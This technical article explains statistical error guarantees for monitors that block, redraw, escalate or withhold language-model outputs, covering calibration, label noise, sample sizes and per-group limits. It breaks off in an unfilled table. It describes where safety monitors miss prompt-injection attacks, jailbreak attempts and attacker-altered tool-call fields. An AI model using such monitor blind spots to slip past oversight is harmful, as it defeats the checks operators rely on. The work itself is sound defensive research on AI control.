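# Error guarantees for language models that resample, escalate or abstain when a monitor objects

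## How a monitor gates a model's output, and what an error guarantee says

Large language models sometimes give wrong or harmful answers, and training has so far reduced both problems without eliminating either. Developers therefore often run a monitor alongside the model, which scores each piece of output and can withhold it from the user. Monitors also let some bad outputs through and block some good ones, and the balance depends on how strict the operator makes the cut-off. An error guarantee is a mathematical statement that, if certain assumptions hold, a specified error rate will stay at or below a limit the operator set beforehand, such as 6% wrong answers among those that users receive.

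### From draft to released output

The generator is the model that writes the text. Given a prompt, it writes a draft, which may be a whole answer, one step of a calculation or a proposed action. The monitor then scores the draft, giving higher scores to drafts that look better. It accepts the draft if the score is at or above a threshold λ, which the operator has already fixed, and rejects it otherwise. Misuse detectors usually give higher scores to more dangerous drafts, so the inequality is reversed, but everything else stays the same.

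An accepted draft goes to the user. After a rejection, the system can draw again from the same prompt, which will often produce a different draft because generators pick their words partly at random. It can also escalate the case to a slower, more accurate reviewer, either a stronger model or a person, or abstain and give the user no answer. The release policy is the complete rule for when each of these happens, including how many redraws the system may make. A guarantee about what users receive has to cover this whole rule. The monitor's error rate on a single draft is not enough, because every redraw is another chance for the monitor to accept a wrong draft.

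Escalation takes several forms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes a rule with two thresholds. A monitor that needs little compute decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system that can escalate in the middle of an answer. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system pauses the text on its way to the user, and a separate check then blocks the answer or lets it resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor for unauthorised actions by the later Astra model. When this monitor raises an alarm in the chat and coding products, the user may have to review the action before the task continues (escalation to a person), while through the programming interface the task stops (abstention).

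Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that fits the four actions less neatly. When the safety classifiers block a request, it goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model than Fable 5. The user may still get an answer, so statistically this is a release, and the error count should include Opus 4.8's mistakes.

### Where the score comes from

An internal monitor reads numbers that the generator has already computed. The simplest is a linear probe. While a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, the token's activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. In the basic version that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, it then averages over all the tokens. With xⱼ for the activations at token j, n for the number of tokens, w for the weights and b for a constant,

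score = σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit w and b on examples whose labels they know.

Because a probe is this simple, running it takes very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion. Probes can also be accurate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that could lead to significant harm.

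Token probabilities are another internal signal. The generator assigns a probability to every token it writes, and an unusually improbable token can mark a weak spot in the reasoning. The operator gets these probabilities without running another model, but they can be a poor guide. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested them on mathematical solutions by a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scoring each step by its least probable token. Using this score, the monitor flagged around half of the wrong solutions when set to allow false alarms on roughly 30% of correct ones. A separate model trained to grade mathematical steps flagged more than 90% of the wrong solutions at the same false-alarm rate.

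One can also ask the generator the same question ten times and score a draft by the share of answers that reach the draft's conclusion. This requires no access to activations or probabilities, so an outside customer can do it, but it multiplies the compute needed for generation. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the wrong draft still gets a perfect score.

The grader in the Mistral experiment is an external verifier, a separate model that reads the draft's text and has no access to the generator's internals. It can be a specialist model or a general language model instructed to judge. The operator has to run this second model on every draft, or every step. External verifiers also combine well with probes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an external classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards)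 than two external classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. In their production system, the probe runs on all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system refuses 0.05% of queries, or roughly one for every 110 escalations.

For a system that has to release or reject outputs, the useful measures of a monitor are its error rates at the chosen threshold. Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad example as more suspicious than a random good one. AUROC involves no threshold, so it can mislead anyone who has to set one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on an AI agent facing malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. The probe had a high AUROC of 0.922, but at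 the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and labels the test as short of support, but the two missing cases are unlikely to explain the failure to detect any of the 38.

### One draw per prompt

Take a generator that gets 80% of its drafts right, so that its base error, written μ, is 20%. The monitor accepts 90% of correct drafts (the true-accept rate, h) and 20% of wrong ones (the false-accept rate, f). The release policy is as plain as possible, with one draw per prompt, release if the monitor accepts and abstention if it does not. The operator wants at most 6% errors among released outputs. For 1,000 prompts the expected counts are these:

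| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong draft | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The system answers 760 prompts, a release rate of 76%. The same table gives four error rates, which differ mainly in their denominators.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Released risk: errors among released outputs | 40 / 760 | 5.3% |
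| Released-and-wrong rate: wrong outputs among all prompts | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| False-alarm rate: rejections among correct drafts | 80 / 800 | 10% |
| Missed-detection rate: acceptances among wrong drafts | 40 / 200 | 20% |

The target applies to released risk, which in general is μf / (μf + (1 − μ)h). In the example, released risk is 5.3%, slightly below the 6% limit.

It is easy to claim a guarantee on one of these rates when it holds only for another. Suppose the monitor rejects half of all drafts at random. The released-and-wrong rate drops from the unmonitored 20% to 10%, but the released risk is still 20%, so a user who receives an answer is as likely to receive a wrong one as before. Rejecting every draft would lower the released-and-wrong rate to zero, but the system would never answer.

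Released risk depends on the generator's base error rate as well as the monitor's false alarm and missed detection rates. If the prompts become harder and the generator is wrong 40% of the time, but the monitor's two rates stay the same, the system releases 540 correct drafts and 80 wrong ones out of 1,000 prompts. Released risk rises from 5.3% to 12.9%, more than twice the limit.

### Calibration data and exchangeability

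The table treated the rates as known, but a real operator has to estimate them from a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples kept apart from the training data and used to choose λ. The estimate can be too low by chance. If the true released risk at some threshold is 8%, a sample of 100 released outputs will still show five or fewer errors about 18% of the time, and an operator who relied on that sample alone would wrongly believe that the threshold met the 6% target. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, start from this gap between true and measured risk. Searching for the setting with the lowest measured risk tends to favour settings whose measured risk is low by chance. They instead fix a target level α first, then keep only settings whose true risk is unlikely to exceed α, allowing for the uncertainty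 of the measurement.

Any such allowance needs an assumption connecting the calibration examples to the prompts that arrive later. The familiar assumption is that all of them are independent draws from the same distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that reordering the combined calibration and deployment examples would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

Draws can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose a box holds five drafts, one of them wrong, and they are drawn one at a time without being put back. The chance of drawing the wrong one first and a right one second is 1/5. The chance of drawing a right one first and the wrong one second is 4/5 × 1/4, which is also 1/5. The draws are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. They are not independent, because once the wrong draft is out, every later draft is certain to be right.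 Suppose also that the first four draws are the calibration set and the fifth is the draft a user receives. The wrong draft is equally likely to be in any of the five positions, so the user gets it with probability 1/5. Guarantees based on exchangeability require that the next example be no more likely to be the bad one than any of the examples already seen. This condition no longer holds if the operator calibrates on last winter's customers and then opens the service to a different group of people.

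### Three strengths of guarantee

The weakest useful guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If 100 companies calibrate the same system, each on its own random sample, a 6% guarantee of this type allows half of them to have a true error rate of 4% and the other half 8%, and no company knows which half it is in. Conformal risk control, which Schirmer and colleagues use, gives this type of guarantee whenever the data are exchangeable.

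A stronger guarantee holds with confidence 1−δ, where the failure probability δ is the chance that calibration yields a threshold that breaks the limit. If δ is 5%, at most about five of the 100 companies would have a true error rate above 6%, though the guarantee doesn't restrict how far above. Schirmer and colleagues note that this guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and typically a larger calibration set.

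This version also requires more than exchangeability, as Gao points out for thresholds set from ranked calibration scores. Suppose prompts come in batches, half of the batches are easy and half are hard, and the calibration set and the next prompt always come from the same batch. At a certain threshold, the released-and-wrong rate is 1% in easy batches and 9% in hard ones, so it is 5% overall, above the limit of 4%. Half the time, the operator calibrates on an easy batch, sees a rate of about 1%, and approves the threshold. The chance of approving a threshold that breaks the limit for the whole population is therefore far above 5%, even though the examples are exchangeable. A guarantee about the average error on the next prompt can still hold, because that prompt comes from the same batch as the calibration set.

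Both promises concern a single calibration, but operators of a live service check repeatedly, and each check could lead to a wrong conclusion. If an operator runs 20 independent monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion is 64%. An anytime-valid guarantee holds across the whole data stream, so the chance of any wrong conclusion stays within 5% however many checks the operator runs and whenever they stop. Farzaneh and Simeone obtain such guarantees from e-processes, which track evidence as it accumulates, and use them to reduce the number of labels that calibration needs.

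Developers' own documents from 2026 report a different kind of measurement. Cunningham and colleagues observed the 0.05% refusal rate when they ran their system in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. In earlier experiments, they set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. They state no bound with a confidence level for either figure. A refusal rate also differs from a false-alarm rate because it includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones and divides by all traffic. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data, the kind of tuning that Farzaneh and Simeone contrast with a guarantee. OpenAI reports that the monitors on GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set, but gives no false-alarm rate with these figures.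 The cybersecurity figure means a missed-detection rate of 19.4%, close to the 20% in the running example, but one cannot convert it into a released risk without a base error for real traffic. Anthropic describes the cut-off for Fable 5 as a "safety margin", deliberately wide enough to block many requests that are probably benign. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin while reporting fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Such a margin accepts more false alarms to reduce missed detections, but Anthropic specifies no α or δ for it.

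## Choosing the error, the unit and the labels

An operator who wants to replace a safety margin with a stated limit first has to decide which mistakes count toward the limit, what span of output it covers, and who judges whether a mistake occurred. The same calibration formulas work for very different choices, so the operator can't detect a poor choice from the mathematics.

### Which error, and who bears it

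In the running example, false alarms deprive 80 of every 1,000 users of a correct answer, and missed detections give 40 users a wrong one. Limiting one of these errors does not limit the other. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms, however many wrong answers it misses.

Schirmer and colleagues focus on limiting false alarms, which doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a given share of harmful outputs. In their tests on harmful content, the limit held on both datasets, but the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs on one and fewer than 80% on the other. The verifier for the first dataset had trained on similar material, while the one for the second was a general-purpose safeguard model.

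Which error to limit depends on the consequences of each. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time if rejected drafts go to a human, and leaves the user without an answer if they are discarded. A missed detection in a misuse monitor may hurt someone who has never used the system.

The denominator needs the same care. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps. Its loss is one if the agent carries out a harmful action and zero otherwise, including when the safeguard holds the action back. The formula averages this loss over all proposed actions, although the paper presents a 1% setting as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the agent carries out only a quarter of its proposals without asking, up to 4% of the actions it carries out this way could be harmful. Similarly, released risk equals the released-and-wrong rate divided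 by the release rate. An operator who wants 6% released risk while answering 76% of prompts needs a released-and-wrong rate of at most 4.6%.

### From one step to a whole task

Many monitors score an answer piece by piece, while users experience interruptions per task. Suppose each step of a harmless task has a chance p of a false alarm, independently of the other steps. One step passes quietly with probability 1 − p, and all n steps do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

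chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per step, this comes to 23% for five steps and 40% for ten.

Steps are rarely independent in practice, but Gao gives bounds that hold under any dependence. The chance that a task has at least one alarm lies between p and min(1, np). It is at least p because a task has an alarm whenever its first step does, and it equals p if every task with an alarm has one at every step. It is at most np because adding up the chances for each step counts a task once for each alarm, and it equals np if no task has more than one. For ten steps at 5%, the rate per task could be anything from 5% to 50%, and measuring the rate per step more precisely will not narrow that range.

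An operator who wants to interrupt at most 5% of harmless ten-step tasks can allow a 0.5% false alarm rate per step, which is safe however the errors are related. Assuming independence would raise the allowance only to 0.51%. The 0.5% limit is much stricter than necessary when errors cluster, and there is some evidence that they do. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the kind of attack. Splitting a 10% error allowance between the stages gave an actual failure rate of 7.3% on average. Li compared pairs of stages run by the same model, pairs run by different models, and pairs with shuffled inputs. The stages tended to fail together because some inputs were hard for both, so using a different model for the second stage would probably not make the errors independent.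 With enough cases labelled for both stages, Li obtained a bound 13.7% tighter than the sum of the stages' separate bounds. Combining separate certificates for each stage with data on how often both fail tightened the bound by only 0.6%.

Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the sums. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) treats an agent's complete run, with all its tool calls, as a single example. The steps within a run may then depend on each other in any way, provided that complete runs are exchangeable. This leaves fewer examples for calibration, since 100 labelled runs of ten steps count as 100 examples, not 1,000. The operator also has to define a run to match how the system will be used, including any redraws.

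### Who decides what counts as wrong

A guarantee covers only the errors that the calibration labels record. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured the consequences for systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Benchmarks usually count a query as correct if it returns the same table as a reference query. Liu and colleagues call the procedure for this check an oracle. The common oracle runs both queries on a single database, where queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. A stricter one, the test suite, runs them on dozens of databases with the same structure and requires matching results on all of them.

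The experiment used four models and 508 questions. For each question a model wrote 50 queries, and the system grouped those that returned the same result. It answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the 50 as its confidence score. Conformal risk control used half of the questions to set the confidence threshold for releasing an answer, aiming to release wrong answers on at most 10% of questions, and the other half served as the test. The researchers repeated the calibration and test over 200 random splits.

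With single-database labels, the measured rate was close to 10%, as intended. When the test suite relabelled the same answers, the rate rose by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points, depending on the model and the way of splitting the data. Five other confidence scores did not solve the problem, including two that never look at execution results. Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two of the models without seeing either oracle's labels:

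| Released-and-wrong rate according to | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database (used for calibration) | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The stricter oracle underestimated the error rate of one model and overestimated that of the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that the suite accepted, and agreed with only about 36% of its rejections. Some of the disagreement comes from faulty reference queries. One searches for a student called "timmothy" in a database that stores the name as "Timmothy". It finds nothing, so a model that finds the student's phone number is marked wrong. The expert figures cover one set of generated answers from each of two models, and all four models belong to the Qwen family, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems. But on both models the experts found far more errors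 than the 10% that the calibration was meant to allow.

The effect of label errors on a certified rate follows from simple algebra. Let r be the true released risk, s the share of wrong outputs that the labeller marks as wrong, and e the share of correct outputs that it marks as wrong. The measured risk is

m = s·r + e·(1 − r) = e + (s − e)·r.

If the labeller catches half of the wrong outputs and never faults a correct one, a measured risk of 6% means a true risk of 12%. If it catches 80% and faults 2% of correct outputs, a measured 6% means a true 5.1%. When s > e, the measured risk can never fall below e, so a labeller that faults 7% of correct outputs makes a 6% target impossible to certify without a correction. Random mistakes tend to make calibration too cautious. If 5% of labels flip at random, a true risk of 6% is measured as 10.4%. The single-database labels were dangerous because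 they tended to err by accepting wrong answers.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this relation to test a model with a large set of outputs labelled by a language model judge. They estimate s and e on a small set with human labels, convert the target α into the measured limit e + (s − e)·α, and then lower that limit to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. This allowance can be large, because solving the equation for r means dividing by s − e, so a judge that barely separates right from wrong gives very unstable results. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and faults 10% of correct ones. Even with unlimited judged outputs, one of their cases needs about 200 human-labelled examples to narrow the true rate to a range ten percentage points wide, which is much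 too wide for checking a 6% target.

The values of s and e must also come from the outputs whose risk is being estimated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them for another model assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. A monitor can break this assumption within a single system, because the wrong drafts it releases are the ones that looked convincing. Suppose a judge catches 160 of the 200 wrong drafts in the running example, but only 10 of the 40 that the monitor accepted. Its s is 80% over all drafts and 25% over released ones. If it never faults a correct draft, it will report a released risk of 1.3% when the true risk is 5.3%.

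*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem in a deployed system, where a judge that recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns reported no failures in one batch. That zero does not put an upper limit on the true failure rate. The one-fifth figure also cannot safely be used to correct the results for other batches, because that figure counts kinds of failure, while the judge's reports count individual conversation turns.

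A judge can also abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge against human labels so that, with confidence 1 − δ, its error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a limit. Uncertain cases go to a web search and then, if necessary, to a person. This makes the allowance for label error easy to calculate. If at most 2% of the judge's verdicts on released outputs are wrong, and people label the rest correctly, the true and measured risks differ by at most two percentage points. Certifying a risk of at most 6% then requires showing that the measured risk is at most 4%.

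### Over whom the average runs

Even with perfect labels, an average error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied agents that fill in the fields of tool calls, such as the recipient and the text of an email. They count a violation when the system lets through a value that untrusted text, such as a malicious web page, has changed against the user's wishes. The fields have different roles, so outside text may legitimately influence the body of an email but should not decide who receives a payment.

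If a role makes up a share p of all fields and the overall violation rate is at most α, the rate within that role can be as high as α/p, because all the violations may occur in that role. Fields that name a target, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall limit allows a violation rate of about 8% among them. In one test on recorded agent runs, a threshold calibrated to a 10% overall limit produced 2.9% violations overall but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

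Rahman and colleagues instead calibrate a separate threshold for each role. With a 1% limit, this kept violations in target fields at or below 0.3% for all six models. When the system rejected every flagged call, however, the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks, compared with 27.4% under a single threshold with a looser 10% limit and 35.1% with no defence. Rare roles are also difficult because this method cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1) with n calibration examples. A 1% limit needs 99 examples, but fields holding passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set. The researchers pooled them with other high-risk roles, so the guarantee covers the pool and not credentials alone.

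A user might want the 6% limit to hold for their own prompt. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no useful method can promise this without further assumptions. They study prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain an unknown value. They build on earlier proofs that intervals with a guarantee for each input would have to be infinitely long on average for almost every input, unless inputs repeat exactly.

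The reasoning carries over to releasing and abstaining. If one generator is always right, and a second is identical except that it is wrong on a cluster of one in a million prompts, a calibration set of 1,000 examples will miss the cluster 99.9% of the time. When it does, and the monitor's scores are the same for both generators, the operator can't tell them apart. To keep the released-and-wrong rate at 6% for every prompt, the system must answer prompts in the cluster at most 6% of the time with the second generator. It must therefore answer the same prompts almost as rarely with the perfect one. Because the cluster could be anywhere, the system would have to refuse nearly everything.

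Weakening the guarantee helps only if the operator gives up on covering every conceivable group. Suppose the released-and-wrong rate must stay at or below 6% in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of prompts. An overall rate of 0.6% would be enough, because a group of that size with a rate above 6% would by itself push the overall rate above 0.6%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no method can do substantially better than imposing such a strict overall limit.

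An error limit is easier to guarantee for groups that the operator lists in advance. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) constructs prediction sets whose error limit holds on average within each listed group, even when the groups overlap. For language models that may abstain, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard science questions. When the mix of questions changed, a single threshold broke the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. With the original mix, the separate thresholds produced no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, but the share of questions those models answered was 22 and 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold.

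## Checking whether the target can be reached

Some error targets cannot be met at any threshold. The generator may make too many mistakes, the monitor may fail to distinguish too many of them from correct drafts, or there may be too few labelled examples to support any threshold. An operator can check for all three problems before calibrating, mostly with simple arithmetic.

### The least a system must withhold

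Suppose the system releases a share p of all drafts and keeps the released risk at or below α. The wrong drafts it releases then make up at most αp of all drafts. The wrong drafts it withholds make up at most 1 − p, because it withholds only that many drafts in total. Together these two groups contain every wrong draft, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Solving for the share withheld, 1 − p, gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

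*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) proposes this abstention floor as a test to run before any calibration. In the running example, the floor is (0.20 − 0.06) / 0.94, or 14.9%. A perfect monitor would withhold 149 of the 200 wrong drafts in every 1,000 and release everything else, leaving 51 errors among 851 outputs. The monitor in the example withholds 240 drafts per 1,000, or 24%.

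A system that withheld drafts at random would have to withhold 70% of them, or 1 − α/μ, to cut its released-and-wrong rate from 20% to 6%. Kotte checked how much a perfect monitor withheld on 159 combinations of model, dataset and target where the base error exceeded the target. The monitor withheld less than 1 − α/μ in 156 of them, and never less than the floor.

Kotte also applied the floor to named-entity extraction, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The loss for each text was one minus F1, a score that combines the share of extracted names that are right with the share of actual names found. On news articles, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42, so it would have to withhold at least 35.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% target. The 72-billion-parameter version had an average loss of 0.24, which lowers the floor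 to 15.6%. When Kotte relaxed the target to 30%, above the larger model's average loss, that model could answer every test item.

The floor may be too optimistic when an extraction can be partly right, because its calculation relies on the system being able to meet the target by withholding only outputs that are completely wrong. If losses were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target were 25%, the floor would be 33%, but even a perfect monitor would have to withhold half of the outputs.

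The operator also has to estimate μ from a sample. With 1,000 labelled drafts, Kotte's correction puts the true base error at most 3.9 percentage points below the measured one, at 95% confidence. An operator who finds 200 errors in those drafts can therefore be confident only that the floor is at least 10.8%.

The floor applies to systems that can only release or withhold the draft they have. Redraws and escalation can do better because they may replace a wrong draft with a right one. But redrawing has its own limit, since it cannot help when every draft is wrong. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) estimates this limit by counting the calibration questions on which every draft is wrong, then counting the next question as a failure too. If there were three such questions among 99, a system that always answers could not guarantee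 an error rate below 4 in 100.

### How well the scores order the drafts

The monitor in the running example withholds 91 more drafts per 1,000 than the floor requires. Its released risk is 5.3%, so it could release about nine of its rejected drafts at random and still stay within 6%. The other 82 of the 91 are due to imperfect ordering, because the monitor rejects 80 correct drafts while accepting 40 wrong ones. Each correct draft it rejects lowers the release rate and raises the error rate among released outputs, so the system has to catch more wrong drafts to meet the same target.

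In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real monitors with one that accepts every correct draft before any wrong one. When the generator is right 80% of the time, such a monitor could release up to 80% of drafts without error. At the example's release rate of 76%, the released risk of 5.3% therefore comes entirely from the monitor's imperfect ordering of drafts.

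Recalibrating the scores usually doesn't help. Developers often adjust scores so that, for example, drafts scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the top 76% will be the same drafts, with the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot tested a common adjustment called temperature scaling on image classifiers. It can reorder some examples, and it made the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it left the gap to perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, which changes the order more, narrowed the gap most.

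The target also sets a requirement for the monitor's two acceptance rates. Rearranging the formula for released risk gives

h / f ≥ μ(1 − α) / (α(1 − μ)).

With a base error of 20% and a 6% target, the monitor must accept correct drafts at no less than 3.9 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The example's monitor meets this requirement because it accepts 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.5. If the base error rose to 40%, the required ratio would be 10.4, and the operator would need a different threshold or a better monitor.

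AUROC doesn't show whether the target can be reached, because it measures only how often the monitor rates a wrong draft as more suspicious than a correct one, with ties counted as half. A useless monitor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If the monitor in the example reports only "accept" or "reject", it rejects the wrong draft and accepts the correct one in 72% of pairs, and gives both the same verdict in 26%. Its AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85.

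A second monitor recognises 70% of wrong drafts with certainty but scores the other 30% exactly as it scores correct drafts. Its AUROC is also 0.85 (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). After it rejects the 140 wrong drafts it recognises, 60 of the remaining 860 drafts are wrong, so the released risk is 7.0%. A stricter threshold would remove the same proportion of the remaining correct and wrong drafts, leaving the risk at 7.0%. The second monitor therefore can't meet the 6% target at any threshold, although the first monitor meets it with the same AUROC.

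Small improvements in AUROC may therefore make no difference to what an operator can guarantee. Kotte combined several confidence scores into one, which raised AUROC in 23 of 34 cases and by an average of 0.004 across all 34. The combined score did not make any target achievable that the individual scores had missed.

### How many labelled examples a threshold needs

Suppose an operator wants a monitor to raise false alarms on at most a share α of safe drafts, with confidence 1 − δ. The monitor gives more suspicious drafts higher scores, and the operator uses it to score m independent safe examples. The highest threshold these data can support is the largest of the m scores, with an alarm only for drafts that score above it.

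Even this threshold may be too low. Consider the score that exactly a share α of all safe drafts exceed. The threshold causes too many false alarms only if all m examples happened to fall below that score. Each falls below it with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived this minimum for classifiers in general. With δ = 5%, it gives these sample sizes:

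| False-alarm limit α | Safe examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With fewer examples, the method can't certify any finite threshold, so the only safe choice is never to raise an alarm. If the limit applies to whole tasks, the number of examples is the number of tasks, not steps.

If an operator ignores this uncertainty, the false-alarm rate will often exceed its target. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose a threshold that 5% of the safe calibration examples exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, an operator with 100 safe examples has to choose a threshold that only one of them exceeds, instead of five.

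A similar minimum applies to released risk. If every released output in the calibration set is correct, 49 of them are enough to certify a 6% limit with 95% confidence, provided the operator fixed the threshold in advance. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, describe a certificate that accounts for choosing among several candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates, it needs at least 97 calibration examples, even if the system answers all of them correctly.

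A system that makes some errors needs far more data, especially if its true risk is close to the limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a lower bound on the expected number of trials. The bound grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the rate to be excluded. Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of certifying the example system, whose true risk is 5.3%, and at most a 5% chance of certifying one whose risk is 6%. The operator should then expect to label at least 3,800 released outputs, which takes about 5,000 prompts. If the true risk were 3%, the bound would be only about 200 outputs.

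Lowering the risk by answering fewer prompts does not always make certification easier. Wang and colleagues measure the safety margin as the release rate times the difference between the target and the released risk. The example system's margin is 0.76 × (0.06 − 0.053), or 5.6 errors per 1,000 prompts. A system that answered only 5% of prompts and never made a mistake would have a smaller margin, 3 per 1,000, because so few of its calibration prompts would produce an output to check. They also point out that failing to get a certificate does not show that a system is unsafe.

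### Rare and severe harms

For a severe harm, an operator might want to allow at most one harmful output in 10,000. Certifying that limit by testing alone takes about 30,000 labelled outputs, none of them harmful. If one is harmful, the test needs about 47,000.

Public test sets are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, one of the eight, which has 313 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on 520 prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, which may produce harmful answers much more or less often than ordinary traffic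 does.

Limiting missed detections is harder still, because the operator needs examples of the harm itself. To show that a monitor misses at most 5% of harmful drafts, the operator needs at least 59 harmful drafts generated as they would be in actual use. If one draft in 10,000 is harmful, finding 59 means labelling about 590,000 drafts. Writing harmful examples by hand takes much less work, but the guarantee then covers only drafts like the handwritten ones, and the monitor may respond quite differently to real ones.

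The operator needs a smaller sample if other methods can rule out harm in most situations. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this point about ordinary software. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion through testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. But if a proof rules out failures on all inputs except a small share w, the overall failure rate is w times the rate within that share, and only that share needs testing.

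The same calculation applies to an AI agent that can send payments in only 1% of its tasks. Limiting wrongful payments to one in 10,000 tasks overall means limiting them to one in 100 among the tasks where it can pay, which takes 299 clean examples instead of about 30,000. This reduction works only if access controls prevent payments in the other 99%. A monitor classifying those tasks as harmless would not be enough, because the monitor's error rate would have to be known to the same precision.

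### An audit of activation monitors

Gao's audit shows how these problems arise in practice. It covers four settings. In one, the monitor has to recognise high-stakes conversations, and in another it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The other two use agents built on models from the Qwen2.5-7B family. In AgentDojo, a test environment that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools, the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out those instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task.

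These models are small, and Gao read activations from a single layer for both agents, so monitors on today's much larger models may perform differently. Gao also did not choose the settings at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often activation monitors fail in general.

Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would not exceed 5% or 10%. The table gives the results for monitors that used only activations. The false-alarm rates observed in the test are in brackets.

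| Setting | Safe calibration units | AUROC | Detected at 5% limit | Detected at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
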